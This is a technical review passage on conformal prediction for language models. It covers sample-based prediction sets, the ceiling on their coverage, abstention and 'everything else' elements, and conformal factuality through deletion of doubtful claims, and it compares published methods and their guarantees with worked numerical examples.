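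Testing many settings at this level is unsafe. As Angelopoulos and Bates show, if N settings are all unsafe and their tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 1 − (1 − δ)ᴺ. For 20 settings and δ = 5%, that is 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of settings, which leaves less room for failures:

| Settings tested | p-value needed | Most failures allowed in 200 |
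|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 12 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 9 |
| 100 | 0.0005 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 0.00005 | 5 |

Ten values for each of three thresholds make 1,000 settings. Testing them in a fixed order and stopping at the first failure avoids dividing the allowed error probability among them, but three thresholds have no natural order. Quach and colleagues therefore used Pareto testing, which finds a good order using part of the calibration data. It discards every setting that another one beats on both coverage and efficiency, sorts the rest from most to least likely to pass, and tests them in that order on fresh questions.

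With probability at least 1 − δ, all the settings that pass are safe, so the developer can pick any of them, even by comparing them on the same data. Quach and colleagues chose the one that best balanced small sets against few wasted samples, counting as wasted any sample drawn after the first admissible answer. If no setting passes, the method returns nothing.

### The experiments of 2023

Quach and colleagues tested the method on three tasks, with models that are small by the standards of 2026:

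| Task | Model | An answer is admissible if |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray reports (MIMIC-CXR) | an image encoder with GPT-2 small | all 14 CheXbert labels match those of the radiologist's report |
| Summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles (CNN/DM) | T5-XL, about 3 billion parameters | its ROUGE-L score against a human summary is at least 0.35 |
| TriviaQA | LLaMA-13B, with 32 solved examples in the prompt | it exactly matches a reference answer, ignoring capitals, articles and punctuation |

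The program could draw up to 20 samples per question, and δ was 5%. Each of the 100 trials used 30% of the available questions for calibration, from about 2,250 for the summaries to 4,700 for the X-rays.

The average miss rate often matched the target and never exceeded it. This is weaker than the guarantee, which applies to individual calibration sets, but it shows that the method left little of the permitted error unused.

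On TriviaQA, averaged over achievable targets, stopping by highest quality or summed quality produced sets less than half as large as drawing a fixed number of samples did. For the longer texts, drawing a fixed number gave sets of competitive size but wasted more samples than stopping by highest quality. The paper also presents a method for selecting individual sentences from the sampled texts, with a separate guarantee.

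These results show that string probability can be useful for ranking answers even where it is useless as a measure of confidence. For one X-ray, the first two reports scored 0.000015 and 0.000020, and both were wrong according to CheXbert's labels. The third scored 0.0054 and was right by the same labels. That score is not a plausible estimate of the chance that the report is correct, but it is about 270 times the next highest. The ranking is sometimes wrong. For an article about hormone therapy, an admissible summary scored 0.51 and an inadmissible one scored 0.91. Such mistakes make the sets larger or the search longer, but the guarantee still holds because the thresholds come from labelled questions.

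The guarantee depends on the test of admissibility. Quach and colleagues prove that it still holds when the test is too strict, as with exact matching. A lenient test is more dangerous, as in conformal abstention. CheXbert's labels do not distinguish left from right, and the X-ray report that counted as correct described scarring at the top of the right lung, while the radiologist had seen it at the top of both lungs and the base of the left.

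Quach and colleagues note that the usual assumption of independent draws from one source does not hold for dialogue in which each prompt depends on earlier ones.

### Sequential greedy filtering

Calibration requires judging every distinct sample for every calibration question, because different settings keep different samples. For the X-rays, that meant judging about 94,000 generated reports per trial, which is feasible for a program but too many for a radiologist.

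Kladny, Schölkopf and Muehlebach (2024), in *Conformal Generative Modeling with Improved Sample Efficiency through Sequential Greedy Filtering*, reduced the number of checks by separating sampling from filtering. Their program first samples answers until it meets a stopping rule. A diversity filter then starts from a random answer and repeatedly adds the one least like those already chosen, until the remaining answers are too similar to the chosen ones. Finally, a quality filter drops the chosen answers that score below a threshold.

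The final set contains an admissible answer only if sampling finds one and each filter keeps one, so its coverage is a product:

P(sampling finds one) × P(first filter keeps one | sampling found one) × P(second filter keeps one | first filter kept one).

Each factor depends on a single threshold, so split conformal prediction can set the three thresholds in turn, using a separate part of the calibration data for each. For an overall coverage of 70%, Kladny and colleagues aimed for about 75.2% in the sampling step and 96.5% in each of the two filters, since 0.752 × 0.965 × 0.965 is about 0.70.

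This design saves labels because the calibration score depends only on how far the program must go to reach the first admissible answer. Once the checker finds one, nobody needs to look at the remaining samples. With 600 calibration questions and a 30% error target, Kladny and colleagues obtained these averages:

| | TriviaQA | X-ray reports | CNN/DM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks per calibration question, Quach and colleagues | 6.6 | 20 | 20 |
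| Checks per calibration question, sequential filtering | 2.9 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| Answers in the set, Quach and colleagues | 2.0 | 14.4 | 6.7 |
| Answers in the set, sequential filtering | 1.2 | 7.4 | 3.7 |

Sequential filtering needs fewer checks because of its design, but its sets are smaller partly because its guarantee is weaker. It guarantees coverage on average over calibration sets. Kladny and colleagues chose ε and δ so that the older method's average coverage, which is at least (1 − ε)(1 − δ), would also be at least 70%. But the older method also had to meet its high-probability guarantee, which requires larger sets. When both methods used the highest quality score to decide when to stop, the older one sometimes produced the smaller sets.

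Both methods also failed to calibrate in some of the X-ray runs (24% for the older method and 20% for the newer one), even though Kladny and colleagues had relaxed the admissibility test because only about 30% of examples met the original one.

Wang, Fan and Wang (2025), in *SAFER*, simplify the sampling step further by drawing the same number of samples for every question. They choose the smallest number for which a Clopper–Pearson bound keeps the miss rate within α. They then use conformal risk control to set a filter that removes the right answers for at most a share β of the questions whose samples included one. The total miss rate is then at most α + β − αβ, or 9.75% if both are 5%. They state that this holds with probability at least 1 − δ over calibration sets, but conformal risk control bounds only the average over those sets, so their proof does not support this. On TriviaQA with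 Llama 3.1 8B, the miss rate averaged 8.4% with a spread of 1.4 points, so some runs probably exceeded 9.75%.

### Predicting how many samples a question needs

Shahrokhi, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Sets for Deep Generative Models via Reduction to Conformal Regression*, returned to the toy formula and estimated p for each question. They call the method Generative Prediction Sets:

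1. On separate training questions, fit a predictor f(x) of the probability that one sample is right. It sees only the question.
2. For each calibration question, record K, the number of samples needed to get the first right answer. If none of the M permitted samples is right, set K to M + 1.
3. Compute the estimate q(x) = ln α / ln(1 − f(x)), rounded up, and the nonconformity score max(0, K − q(x)).
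4. Take the conformal threshold of these scores and add it to q(x) for each new question. Draw that many samples, or abstain if the number is above M.

The problem is now conformal regression, which bounds a predicted number. For example, with a 10% target, predicted success rates of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1 give estimates of 2, 7 and 22 samples. Adding a conformal threshold of 4 raises these to 6, 11 and 26. If the budget is 25 samples, the program abstains on the third question because it would need 26.

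A poor predictor makes the method wasteful, but the guarantee still holds. On average over calibration sets, K is within the planned number for at least 1 − α of questions. This counts abstentions as successes, because the method treats abstaining as returning every possible answer. If the system abstains on half of all questions, a 10% target allows it to miss on 20% of the rest.

The main experiments used GPT-4o-mini and a budget of 25 samples. Shahrokhi and colleagues adjusted α so that both methods gave the same high-probability guarantee, which makes the comparison fairer than the one by Kladny and colleagues. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the model found a right answer within 25 samples for about 85% of questions. Azizi points out that coverage cannot exceed the share of questions for which sampling finds a right answer, unless the system may abstain. The method of Quach and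 colleagues found no valid setting on MATH for error targets below 20%, and found one in every trial only for targets of 25% or above. It calibrates one setting for all questions, so it either answers every question or abstains on every one.

Generative Prediction Sets can abstain on hard questions and answer the others. At a target of about 10%, the better version still returned a set with a right answer for at least 45% of questions on MATH, TriviaQA and GSM8K (school maths problems). Its predictor used the internal state of a smaller model, Phi-2, because GPT-4o-mini's is not accessible. This version did less well on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, where the predictor had only 150 training examples. At targets of 30% or more, where the older method seldom abstained, the two methods produced sets of similar size.

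A developer who fixes the number of samples in advance can generate them all in one batch and know beforehand how much compute this will take. However, the program cannot stop early when the first few answers look convincing.

### What to do with several answers

A set is harder to act on than a single answer. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, object that a prediction set doesn't indicate which member is more credible and leaves the user to choose a strategy. In their example, a doctor examining photographs of skin conditions online could weigh a calibrated probability of a rare but deadly disease against the harm of missing it, but couldn't do this with only a list of three possible diagnoses. They also warn that people misread the coverage figure as the chance that the particular set they see contains the truth.

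*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024), however, reports that people can use such sets effectively.

A list of texts is much harder to compare than a list of short labels, though. For one chest X-ray, Kladny and colleagues show a set of five reports, three of them admissible, while the older method returned 19. A doctor would have to read the whole set, and the guarantee doesn't identify which reports are admissible.

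Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, change the procedure so that the user gets one answer or an abstention. The program draws several answers, discards those that score below a calibrated threshold, and picks at random from the rest. Abstaining is always an option, with a small fixed weight, so it becomes more likely as fewer answers pass. If that weight is 5% and 2 of 20 answers pass, the program abstains about a third of the time. The guarantee limits the average loss, such as the chance that a response contains a false claim, and abstentions count as harmless. It therefore resembles the joint error rate more than coverage.

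Sets are most useful when checking an answer is much easier than producing one. Someone who has forgotten which branch of the US military dates from 1636 may recognise it in a list of three. In one of Kladny and colleagues' TriviaQA examples, the set for this question held the National Guard, the Coast Guard and the Marine Corps. Similarly, a chemist can test a handful of candidate molecules in the laboratory.

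Code is the clearest case. Shahrokhi and colleagues counted a program as admissible if it passed the task's tests. A developer who has such tests can run every program in the set and keep one that passes, so the user never has to choose between candidates. The developer could also sample until a program passes, so the main benefit of calibration is a sampling budget known to be large enough for a stated share of tasks. The guarantee covers only passing the tests, so a program that passes may still fail on inputs they leave out.

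## When no sampled answer is right: the limit on coverage

A prediction set built from samples cannot contain an answer that the model never produced. If the samples include a right answer for only 40% of questions, then even a set that keeps every sample covers only 40% of questions, and no threshold can raise that to 90%. Azizi calls this share matchability. It is a ceiling on coverage:

coverage ≤ P(at least one sampled answer is right).

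Split conformal prediction can meet any coverage target when it can check every possible label. When it can check only sampled answers, some questions have no right answer among the samples, so their nonconformity score has to be infinite. Suppose this happens for 30 of 99 calibration questions and the error target is 10%. The threshold is the 90th smallest score, which is infinite. The method then returns all its samples for every question and still misses the right answer on about 30% of questions.

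Azizi tested three models with roughly 4 to 9 billion parameters on six question sets, drawing 50 answers per question and aiming for 90% coverage. In 16 of the 18 combinations, coverage equalled the ceiling. Coverage reached 90% in only two cases and was as low as 21%, for Gemma 4 E4B on the factual questions of SimpleQA.

### What sets the ceiling

The ceiling on coverage depends on the model, the number of samples and the match function. In *MiRD*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often Llama 3.1 8B produced no right answer to a TriviaQA question, using two kinds of match function. The first requires the similarity between an answer and the reference to reach a threshold. The second requires that the answer entail the reference or the reference entail the answer, and that neither contradict the other.

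| An answer is right if | No right answer in 5 samples | In 10 samples | In 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| similarity is above 0.5 | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| similarity is above 0.6 | 4.9% | 3.4% | 2.4% |
| similarity is above 0.7 | 13.5% | 10.1% | 7.6% |
| one entails the other | 17.8% | 13.8% | 10.7% |

Quadrupling the samples helps less than one might expect, because the model is rarely right on most of the questions that still lack a correct answer. The choice of match function matters more. With five samples, the ceiling on coverage is 99% under the loosest test and 82% under entailment, so a developer can raise it by choosing a looser test, without improving the answers.

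A larger model also helps. Under entailment, Llama 3.1 70B gave no right answer in 20 samples for 4.5% of the questions. But the gain can be modest on obscure facts. Across Azizi's six question sets, the ceiling rose from 61% for Qwen3-8B to 66% for Qwen3-32B, and on SimpleQA even the larger model's ceiling was only 37%. None of these studies measured the leading models of 2026, whose ceilings are probably higher.

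### Calibrating only on the successes

Wang, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *ConU*, dealt with the ceiling by assuming it away. Their method needs no token probabilities. It samples several answers, groups them by meaning, and gives each answer y the score

u(y) = 1 − ½ · f(y) − ½ · (1/K) · Σ s(y, c) · f(c), with the sum running over all K groups c.

Here f is the share of samples in a group, and s is a similarity between 0 and 1. An answer scores low if many samples match it or are similar to it. Suppose that six of ten replies to the *Middlemarch* question name Eliot, three name Austen and one names Brontë, and that any two different novelists have a similarity of 0.2. The scores are then 0.59, 0.78 and 0.90, so a threshold of 0.8 gives a set containing Eliot and Austen.

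For each calibration question, *ConU* uses the score of the correct sampled answer that is most similar to the reference. It therefore requires every calibration question to have a correct sample, and it assumes that every new question has one too. Its guarantee applies only to questions with a correct sample, for which the set contains a correct answer with probability at least 1 − α. If 70% of questions have a correct sample and the set contains a correct answer for 90% of those, the overall coverage is 63%.

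The paper defends the assumption that every new question has a right sample with an exchangeability argument. Since none of the N calibration questions lacks a right sample, a new question should lack one with probability at most 1/(N + 1). But the calibration questions were chosen because they have a right sample, so they aren't exchangeable with new ones. If a model produces no right sample for 300 of 1,000 questions and a developer discards those 300, the bound on the failure rate is 1/701, or 0.14%, when the actual rate is 30%.

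At a 90% target, *ConU* reports coverage of 90% to 100% for seven models on four datasets, with ten samples per question and average set sizes from 1.0 to 4.3. On MedQA, the dataset of medical exam questions, Llama 2 7B's main answer was right for only 38% of questions, yet its sets reached 100% coverage, even at a 99% target. Full coverage requires a right answer among the ten samples for every question, so the test questions were probably also limited to those with a right sample. The paper acknowledges that real use would require a way to check whether a right answer is among the samples.

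In a side experiment to their multiple-choice benchmark, Ye and colleagues drew 20 answers to each of 10,000 TriviaQA questions and accepted only exact matches. With a 90% target, coverage ranged from 76.5% for Falcon-7B to 88.9% for Qwen-72B. They stated that coverage was no longer guaranteed because the 20 samples might not include a right answer.

### An element for "everything else"

To allow for a right answer that the model has not produced, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*, let the prediction set include an element that stands for "everything else". They guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − α, the set contains either the right answer or "everything else". This guarantee covers all questions, including those where no sampled answer is right. A system could meet any target by always returning "everything else", so they aim to include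 it as rarely as possible.

The method requires an estimate of the missing mass, which is the total probability of the answers that have not yet come up. It uses Turing's estimator, which also underlies Kalai and Vempala's theorem and is the share of replies whose meaning has appeared exactly once. If ten replies fall into groups of six, three and one by meaning, the estimate is 1/10. If the groups are four, two, one, one, one and one, it is 4/10.

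To decide when to stop sampling, the program estimates how much one more reply would reduce the missing mass. An answer with probability p is still unseen after t replies with probability (1 − p)ᵗ, and the next reply produces it with probability p. The expected reduction is therefore Σ p² · (1 − p)ᵗ, summed over all answers. The expected number of answers seen exactly twice is about t²/2 times as large, which gives the estimate

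expected reduction ≈ 2 · (answers seen exactly twice) / t².

In the example with six different answers, one appeared twice, so the estimate is 2/100, or two percentage points. The program stops when the gain falls below a cutoff chosen to meet an average sampling budget. The estimate starts at zero because no answer can appear twice in one reply, so the program also needs a minimum number of replies.

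Each sampled answer then gets the score 1 − p̂, where p̂ is its estimated probability, and "everything else" gets 2 minus the missing mass. A calibration question with no right sample takes the score of "everything else", so every question has a finite score and the usual rank argument applies. If few calibration questions lack a right sample, the threshold is below 1 and the program never adds "everything else". If many lack one, the threshold might be 1.6, and the program adds "everything else" wherever the missing mass is at least 0.4.

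Noorani and colleagues compared this with the methods of Quach and colleagues and of Kladny and colleagues, to which they added the same element. All three used the same average number of samples. The table gives the share of sets that included "everything else":

| Task | Coverage target | Quach and colleagues | Kladny and colleagues | Noorani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming geometric shapes | 60% | 40% | 38% | 7% |
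| School maths (GSM8K) | 95% | 70% | 61% | 16% |
| Reasoning about dates | 70% | 32% | 51% | 25% |

On the maths problems, coverage was 95%, and 16% of sets included the extra element, so at least 79% of sets contained the right answer itself. The experiments used only 250 to 300 questions per task, and on the dates task the advantage over Quach and colleagues' method was no larger than the variation between random splits.

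A small missing mass means that another sample is unlikely to produce a new answer, even if none of the answers so far is right. If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, the estimated missing mass is zero. The guarantee still holds, but if such errors are common, the threshold rises until nearly every set includes "everything else". Azizi found signs of this. When the missing mass was used to detect questions with no right sample, its AUROC was 0.55, close to chance. Noorani and colleagues' calibration step flagged 85% of questions, but only 38% of those lacked a right sample. A detector that Azizi trained on labelled questions had an AUROC of 0.78 and flagged 46% of questions, 57% of which lacked a right sample. This comparison used 50 replies per question, so it did not test the stopping rule.

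### Checking whether a target is within reach

*SAFER* first calibrates the number of samples, up to a cap set by the developer, and then filters them. If the Clopper–Pearson bound on the share of questions with no right sample is still above the target at the cap, the program abstains on every question at that target, because it cannot identify which questions lack a right sample. Adding samples cannot increase the share of such questions, so the search for the smallest sufficient number of samples needs no correction for multiple tests.

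An earlier method, TRON, also calibrated the number of samples but assumed that every question would eventually yield a right answer. With a target miss rate of 3% on TriviaQA, its sample sets from OpenChat-3.5 contained no right answer for more than 6% of questions. *SAFER*'s sample sets stayed within the target throughout. For TriviaQA with Llama 3.1 8B, filtering then cut the average set from 7.9 answers to 5.5 at a filter target of 10%, which applies only to questions with at least one right answer among the samples.

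Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, report the lowest error target that a fixed number of samples can support. They call it the minimum risk level:

minimum risk level = (calibration questions with no right sample) / (n + 1).

For targets at or above this level, they set a threshold by conformal risk control. They count every question without a right sample as a miss, so the guarantee applies to all questions. The formula for the minimum risk level gives a slightly low value, because conformal risk control adds one imaginary miss to the count. If 12 of 99 calibration questions have no right sample, the formula gives 12%, but the procedure can only find a threshold for targets of 13% or more.

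Chance variation between calibration sets is a bigger problem. Suppose the model has no right sample for 11% of questions, so a 10% target cannot be met. In about a third of calibration sets of 99 questions, nine or fewer will lack a right sample, and the procedure will accept the target. Its miss rate is then at least 11%. The minimum risk level is therefore an estimate of what is feasible, and a target that passes may still be unattainable. *SAFER*'s bound, with δ = 5%, would accept the target only if four or fewer questions lacked a right sample, which happens in about 1% of such calibration sets.

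The difference matters less with more data. Li and colleagues used about 2,000 calibration questions for each of six datasets, with five models and 20 samples per question. Coverage typically fell short for targets below the minimum risk level and matched or exceeded the target above it. Taking more samples lowered this minimum, but with diminishing returns. The choice of confidence score affected the size of the sets much more than their coverage.

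### Dividing the miss rate

Hu and colleagues fix the number of samples and separate the two ways in which a set can miss. Let f be the share of questions with no right sample, and let r be the share of the other questions for which the filter removes every right answer. Then

miss rate = f + (1 − f) · r.

Let f be the fraction of all questions for which no sampled answer is right, and let r be the miss rate among questions with at least one right sample. The estimate of f is (failures + 1)/(n + 1), where failures is the number of the n calibration questions with no right sample. This estimate is at least f on average over calibration sets. Calibrating the filter keeps r at or below α, so the overall miss rate is at most α + (1 − α) · f, or 14.4% if α is 10% and f is 4.9%.

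Unlike *ConU*, Hu and colleagues keep the questions with no right sample when they calibrate the filter. An answer's score is 1 minus the share of samples that agree with it, so a reference answer that no sample matches scores 1, the maximum. Including these scores cannot lower the threshold, so the filter is at least as safe as one calibrated only on questions with a right sample. With a different score, the guarantee would also require assuming that reference answers to the calibration questions score like right samples for new questions. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that exchangeable questions do not ensure this.

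With the paper's own score, the overall bound is looser than necessary. Failures, the questions with no correct sampled answer, get the worst possible score, so the ordinary conformal argument already counts them. If 5% of questions fail and α is 10%, the threshold falls among the successes and the total miss rate is about 10%, while the bound is 14.5%. If 15% fail, the threshold is 1 and the filter removes nothing, so the miss rate is 15%, while the bound is 23.5%.

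The estimate of f was accurate in the experiments. With five samples and a similarity threshold of 0.6, the failure rate for Llama 3.1 8B averaged 4.86% over 500 random splits, and the estimate averaged 4.91%. The estimate was consistently tighter than a Clopper–Pearson bound, but its guarantee is weaker because an estimate from a single calibration set can be below the true rate.

### Predicting which questions are answerable

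The ceiling on coverage is an average, and it might be much higher for some recognisable group of questions. Azizi's method, CAELUM, tries to find that group before the model has produced any answers. It uses a simple classifier to predict from the question whether the samples will include a right answer, then calibrates a threshold using only the questions predicted to be answerable.

If ρ is the share of this group that has no right sample after all, then

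1 − α − ρ ≤ coverage within the group ≤ 1 − ρ.

With a 10% error target and ρ = 20%, coverage within the group is between 70% and 80%. This guarantee does not assume that a right sample exists, because ρ accounts for the cases where none does. It is conditional on the classifier's prediction, which is observable for a new question, unlike the existence of a right sample.

Across 78 evaluations, coverage averaged 0.74 in the predicted-answerable group and 0.65 overall, against a target of 0.90. The predicted-answerable questions were easier than the full set, so their higher coverage does not mean that the method answered any question better. The classifier was only moderately accurate, with an average AUROC of 0.67. Azizi left out evaluations in which the classifier was barely better than chance or had only one kind of example to learn from. When these are included and true labels replace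 the predictions, the group's coverage rises to 0.83, but a deployed system would not have those labels.

Much of what makes a question unanswerable seems to be shared across models. A classifier trained on one model's failures predicted another model's failures with an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.80 for the model it was trained on. Both figures come from the same questions used for training, so they are weak evidence of how well the classifier would predict failures on new topics.

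### Separating ambiguity from ignorance

A set may need several answers because the question is ambiguous or because the model is guessing. CAELUM tries to distinguish the two by having the model write five clarified versions of the question and answer each one ten times. It then computes three quantities:

- total uncertainty, which is the entropy over the meanings of all 50 answers
- ignorance, which is the average entropy among the answers to a single version
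- ambiguity, which is the total minus the ignorance

The question about South Africa's capital shows the idea. Suppose the model writes one version for each branch of government and always gives the right city for it. The ignorance is zero, and the total and the ambiguity are both 1.10. A model that guesses evenly among three wrong cities in reply to every version also has a total of 1.10, but all of it is ignorance. (The experiments used a related entropy that also takes account of how similar the answers are.)

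The method's results depend on the clarifications. If they only rephrase the question, the answers to each version still vary, and the method misclassifies ambiguity as ignorance. It makes the opposite error when the model doesn't know the answer but its guess changes with the wording.

In practice, the separation was weak. When Azizi used the ambiguity measure to pick out questions labelled as ambiguous, its AUROC was between 0.53 and 0.63. CAELUM also uses the two quantities to adjust the threshold for each question, by the factor

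1 + ambiguity + λ · ignorance,

where λ is the value that gives the smallest sets on separate data. Azizi hoped that a large λ would indicate ignorance and a small one ambiguity. But λ varied widely between random splits, and changing it altered the set size for only 3.6% of test questions. Ignoring the ignorance term altogether gave sets of the same average size, about 2.2 answers. Azizi suggests asking for clarification when ambiguity dominates and looking up information or abstaining when ignorance does, but the measurements are not yet good enough to make that choice reliably.

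### The guarantees compared

A guarantee that is conditional on a right sample cannot tell a user how often the sets are right. The user would also need to know the ceiling, and the product of the two is the overall coverage. The methods differ in whether they supply that second number:

| Method | What it promises | Conditional on a right sample? | When the target is out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
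| *ConU* | Average coverage of at least 1 − α | Yes | Coverage falls short without warning |
| Noorani and colleagues | Average coverage of at least 1 − α, counting "everything else" as a hit | No | "Everything else" appears more often |
| *SAFER* | A limit on sampling failures with high probability, and an average limit on filtering errors | Only the limit on filtering errors | The program rejects the target |
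| Li and colleagues | Average coverage of at least 1 − α, for feasible targets | No | The minimum risk level shows this, subject to chance |
| Hu and colleagues | An average limit on each kind of miss | Only the limit on filtering errors | The overall bound rises |
| Azizi | Average coverage of at least 1 − α − ρ in the predicted-answerable group | No | The bound falls as ρ rises |

*SAFER* and the minimum risk level show a developer, before release, when a target is too strict for the model and the sampling budget. The "everything else" element shows someone reading a particular set that the answer may not be in it. A system could use both, checking the target before release and flagging individual questions afterwards, but the flags would be of little use without a better detector than the missing mass.

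## Conformal factuality: deleting doubtful claims from a long answer

A prediction set is useless when every sampled answer is wrong. But a long answer is rarely wrong throughout, so a system can still keep the parts that are right. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) introduced conformal factuality, which splits an answer into claims, deletes the doubtful ones and returns the rest as a single text. The method limits the chance that this text contains a false claim.

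### Vaguer answers cover more possible truths

Mohri and Hashimoto illustrate the idea with the question of where Abraham Lincoln was born. The full answer is Sinking Spring Farm, Hodgenville, Kentucky. "Kentucky" is also correct, because being born on that farm entails being born in Kentucky. "The United States" is correct too, and would be even if Lincoln had been born in Ohio. The vaguer an answer is, the more possible truths would make it correct.

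An answer y can therefore stand for a set, made up of every statement that entails it:

E(y) = {all statements y′ such that y′ entails y}.

The reference answer y* belongs to this set exactly when y* entails y, which is what it means for y to be correct. So the probability that y is correct equals the probability that its set contains y*, which conformal prediction can control. The program never has to list the set's members, and the user gets one text instead of a shortlist.

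Making the answer vaguer enlarges the set, just as raising the threshold does in split conformal prediction. The vaguest answer, an empty one, makes no claim, so every statement entails it and its set contains everything. The ceiling on coverage that limits sampled prediction sets therefore does not apply here, because the program can keep making the answer vaguer until it is empty.

### From sub-claims to a threshold

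In practice, Mohri and Hashimoto make an answer vaguer by deleting parts of it:

1. A language model splits each answer into sub-claims.
2. A scoring rule gives each sub-claim a confidence score.
3. People label the sub-claims of n calibration answers as true or false. For each answer, the program finds the lowest threshold above which every kept claim is true. This is the score of the highest-scoring false claim, or the lowest possible value if the answer contains none.
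4. The program sorts these n thresholds and takes the k-th smallest as q, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.
5. For a new answer, it deletes every sub-claim that scores q or less, and a language model merges the rest into a text.

Suppose the highest-scoring false claim in each of nine calibration answers is identified, and the nine scores are 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.31, 0.38, 0.44, 0.52, 0.60 and 0.85. With a 20% error target, k is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so q is 0.60. Deleting every claim that scores 0.60 or less removes all the false claims from eight of the nine answers. The ninth still contains a false claim that scored 0.85.

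Here is what this threshold would do to an invented answer about George Eliot:

| Sub-claim | True? | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wrote *Middlemarch* | yes | 0.98 | keep |
| Her real name was Mary Ann Evans | yes | 0.90 | keep |
| She was born in 1819 | yes | 0.72 | keep |
| She was born in Nuneaton | yes | 0.55 | delete |
| Her first novel appeared in 1861 | no | 0.35 | delete |

The false claim is gone, but so is a true one. A better scoring rule would lose fewer true claims, while the guarantee holds for any rule. By the rank argument behind split conformal prediction, the final text is free of false claims with probability at least 1 − α, here 80%, if the new answer is exchangeable with the calibration answers. (The usual upper limit, 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), fails for a model whose answers are often flawless, since deleting claims cannot make a true answer false.)

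This design also saves labelling work, because people judge each sub-claim once instead of judging every shortened version of the answer. This shortcut is valid only if merging the claims neither adds nor removes content.

### GPT-4 on biographies, search questions and maths

Mohri and Hashimoto used GPT-4 to write, split and merge the answers. They took 50 prompts from each of three datasets: requests for biographies (FActScore), Google searches (Natural Questions) and competition maths problems (MATH). They labelled the sub-claims themselves, checking facts on Google, because they had found extensive errors in crowd workers' labels from earlier studies.

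Their most successful scoring rule counts how often a claim recurs. GPT-4 writes five more answers to the same prompt at temperature 1, then classifies each one as supporting the claim, contradicting it or unrelated to it. GPT-4's stated confidence in the claim breaks ties. This rule applies the agreement score from conformal abstention to single claims, and it has the same weakness because a falsehood that the model repeats in every sample gets a high score.

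These are approximate results with frequency scoring:

| Prompts | Answers with no false claim, before | After | Sub-claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 25–30% | 80% | half |
| Google searches | 78% | 93% | a quarter |
| Maths problems | 75% | 90% | a tenth |

On the biographies, the method removed about half the claims from most answers, so it was not keeping easy answers whole and discarding hard ones. In one maths problem, GPT-4 had to add i⁵, i⁻²⁵ and i⁴⁵. It wrongly evaluated i⁻²⁵ as i and got 3i. The filtered solution kept the correct values of the other two terms and left i⁻²⁵ for the reader to evaluate.

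To test the guarantee, Mohri and Hashimoto split each dataset in half at random 1,000 times, calibrating on 25 answers and testing on the other 25. On average, the share of answers without false claims closely matched the target, but it varied between splits with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. Some of this variation comes from chance in the 25 test answers, and some from the threshold, which also changes between splits. For 25 calibration answers and an 80% target, the Beta formula gives a true rate that averages 81%, with a standard deviation of 7.6 points. A developer who calibrates once on so few answers could easily get a true rate closer to 70%.

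### Selecting sentences from a prediction set

Quach and colleagues had already proposed a way to select the reliable parts of a long text. Their method splits every text in a prediction set into sentences, scores each sentence and keeps those above a threshold. It uses Learn Then Test to set the threshold so that, for at least a fraction 1 − δ of calibration sets, all the selected sentences are correct with probability at least 1 − α. This guarantee is stronger than Mohri and Hashimoto's, which averages over calibration sets. But the selected sentences come from several drafts, and someone still has to combine them into one answer.

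The tests used chest X-ray reports and news summaries. The program kept more sentences when a separate classifier scored each one independently than when it relied on the language model's probabilities. The model's probability for a sentence depends on the text before it, so a correct sentence that follows a mistake can get a low score.

The test of correctness was loose. A sentence passed if its ROUGE-L word overlap with some sentence in the human reference was at least 0.4. "The heart is enlarged" and "The heart is not enlarged" have an overlap of 0.89, so either would count as correct if the reference contained the other.

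### Empty answers count as correct

For one of the athletes in the biography test, Mohri and Hashimoto's program deleted every claim, leaving only a suggestion to try a search engine. This output counts as a success under the guarantee because it contains no false claims, just as "I don't know" counts as harmless in conformal abstention.

Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, separate the two ways to succeed:

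P(no unsupported claim) = P(empty) + P(not empty) × P(no unsupported claim | not empty).

They ran conformal factuality on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, which searched Wikipedia before it answered. With a 95% target on Natural Questions, only 17% of answers kept any claim, and 89% of those were fully supported. The formula gives 0.83 + 0.17 × 0.89, or about 98%, so the system met its target with a joint error of about 2%. But the selective risk was 11%, because that share of the answers users would have seen contained an unsupported claim.

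The filter also removed fully supported answers. Before filtering, 65% of the answers were fully supported, so at least 48% of the questions lost such an answer. This happened partly because the calibration set was small. With 30 calibration answers and a 95% target, k is 30, and q is the score of the most convincing unsupported claim in the set. The results were better on TriviaQA, where 51% of answers kept at least one claim and 96% of those were fully supported. All these rates depend on GPT-6 Luna's own labels for which claims the evidence supported.

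*Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found a larger gap. In two cases, only 78% and 72% of non-empty answers were fully supported.

In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose reporting the share of answers that are not empty and the share of non-empty answers that are free of errors. They add a stricter measure, sufficient correctness, which checks whether the remaining text contains enough to answer the question. For example, if a reply to a question about Lincoln's birthplace says only that he was the sixteenth president, it is factual but not sufficiently correct.

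Better scores can reduce the number of true claims deleted, and they don't require a large model. Chen and colleagues found that when the scoring program could read a reference text, a small model trained to recognise entailment did at least as well as much larger language models asked for their confidence. But at high factuality targets, every scoring rule they tried deleted most of the true claims. Other researchers lower the guaranteed level on harder questions to keep more of the answer.

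### When a deletion changes the meaning

A filtered answer can mislead even if every remaining claim is true, as an example from Mohri and Hashimoto shows. GPT-4's original answer to a question about John Estes listed four people of that name and included a note that it was unclear which one the user meant. The filtered answer describes only the blues musician Sleepy John Estes, so someone who wanted another John Estes would no longer learn that the name is ambiguous.

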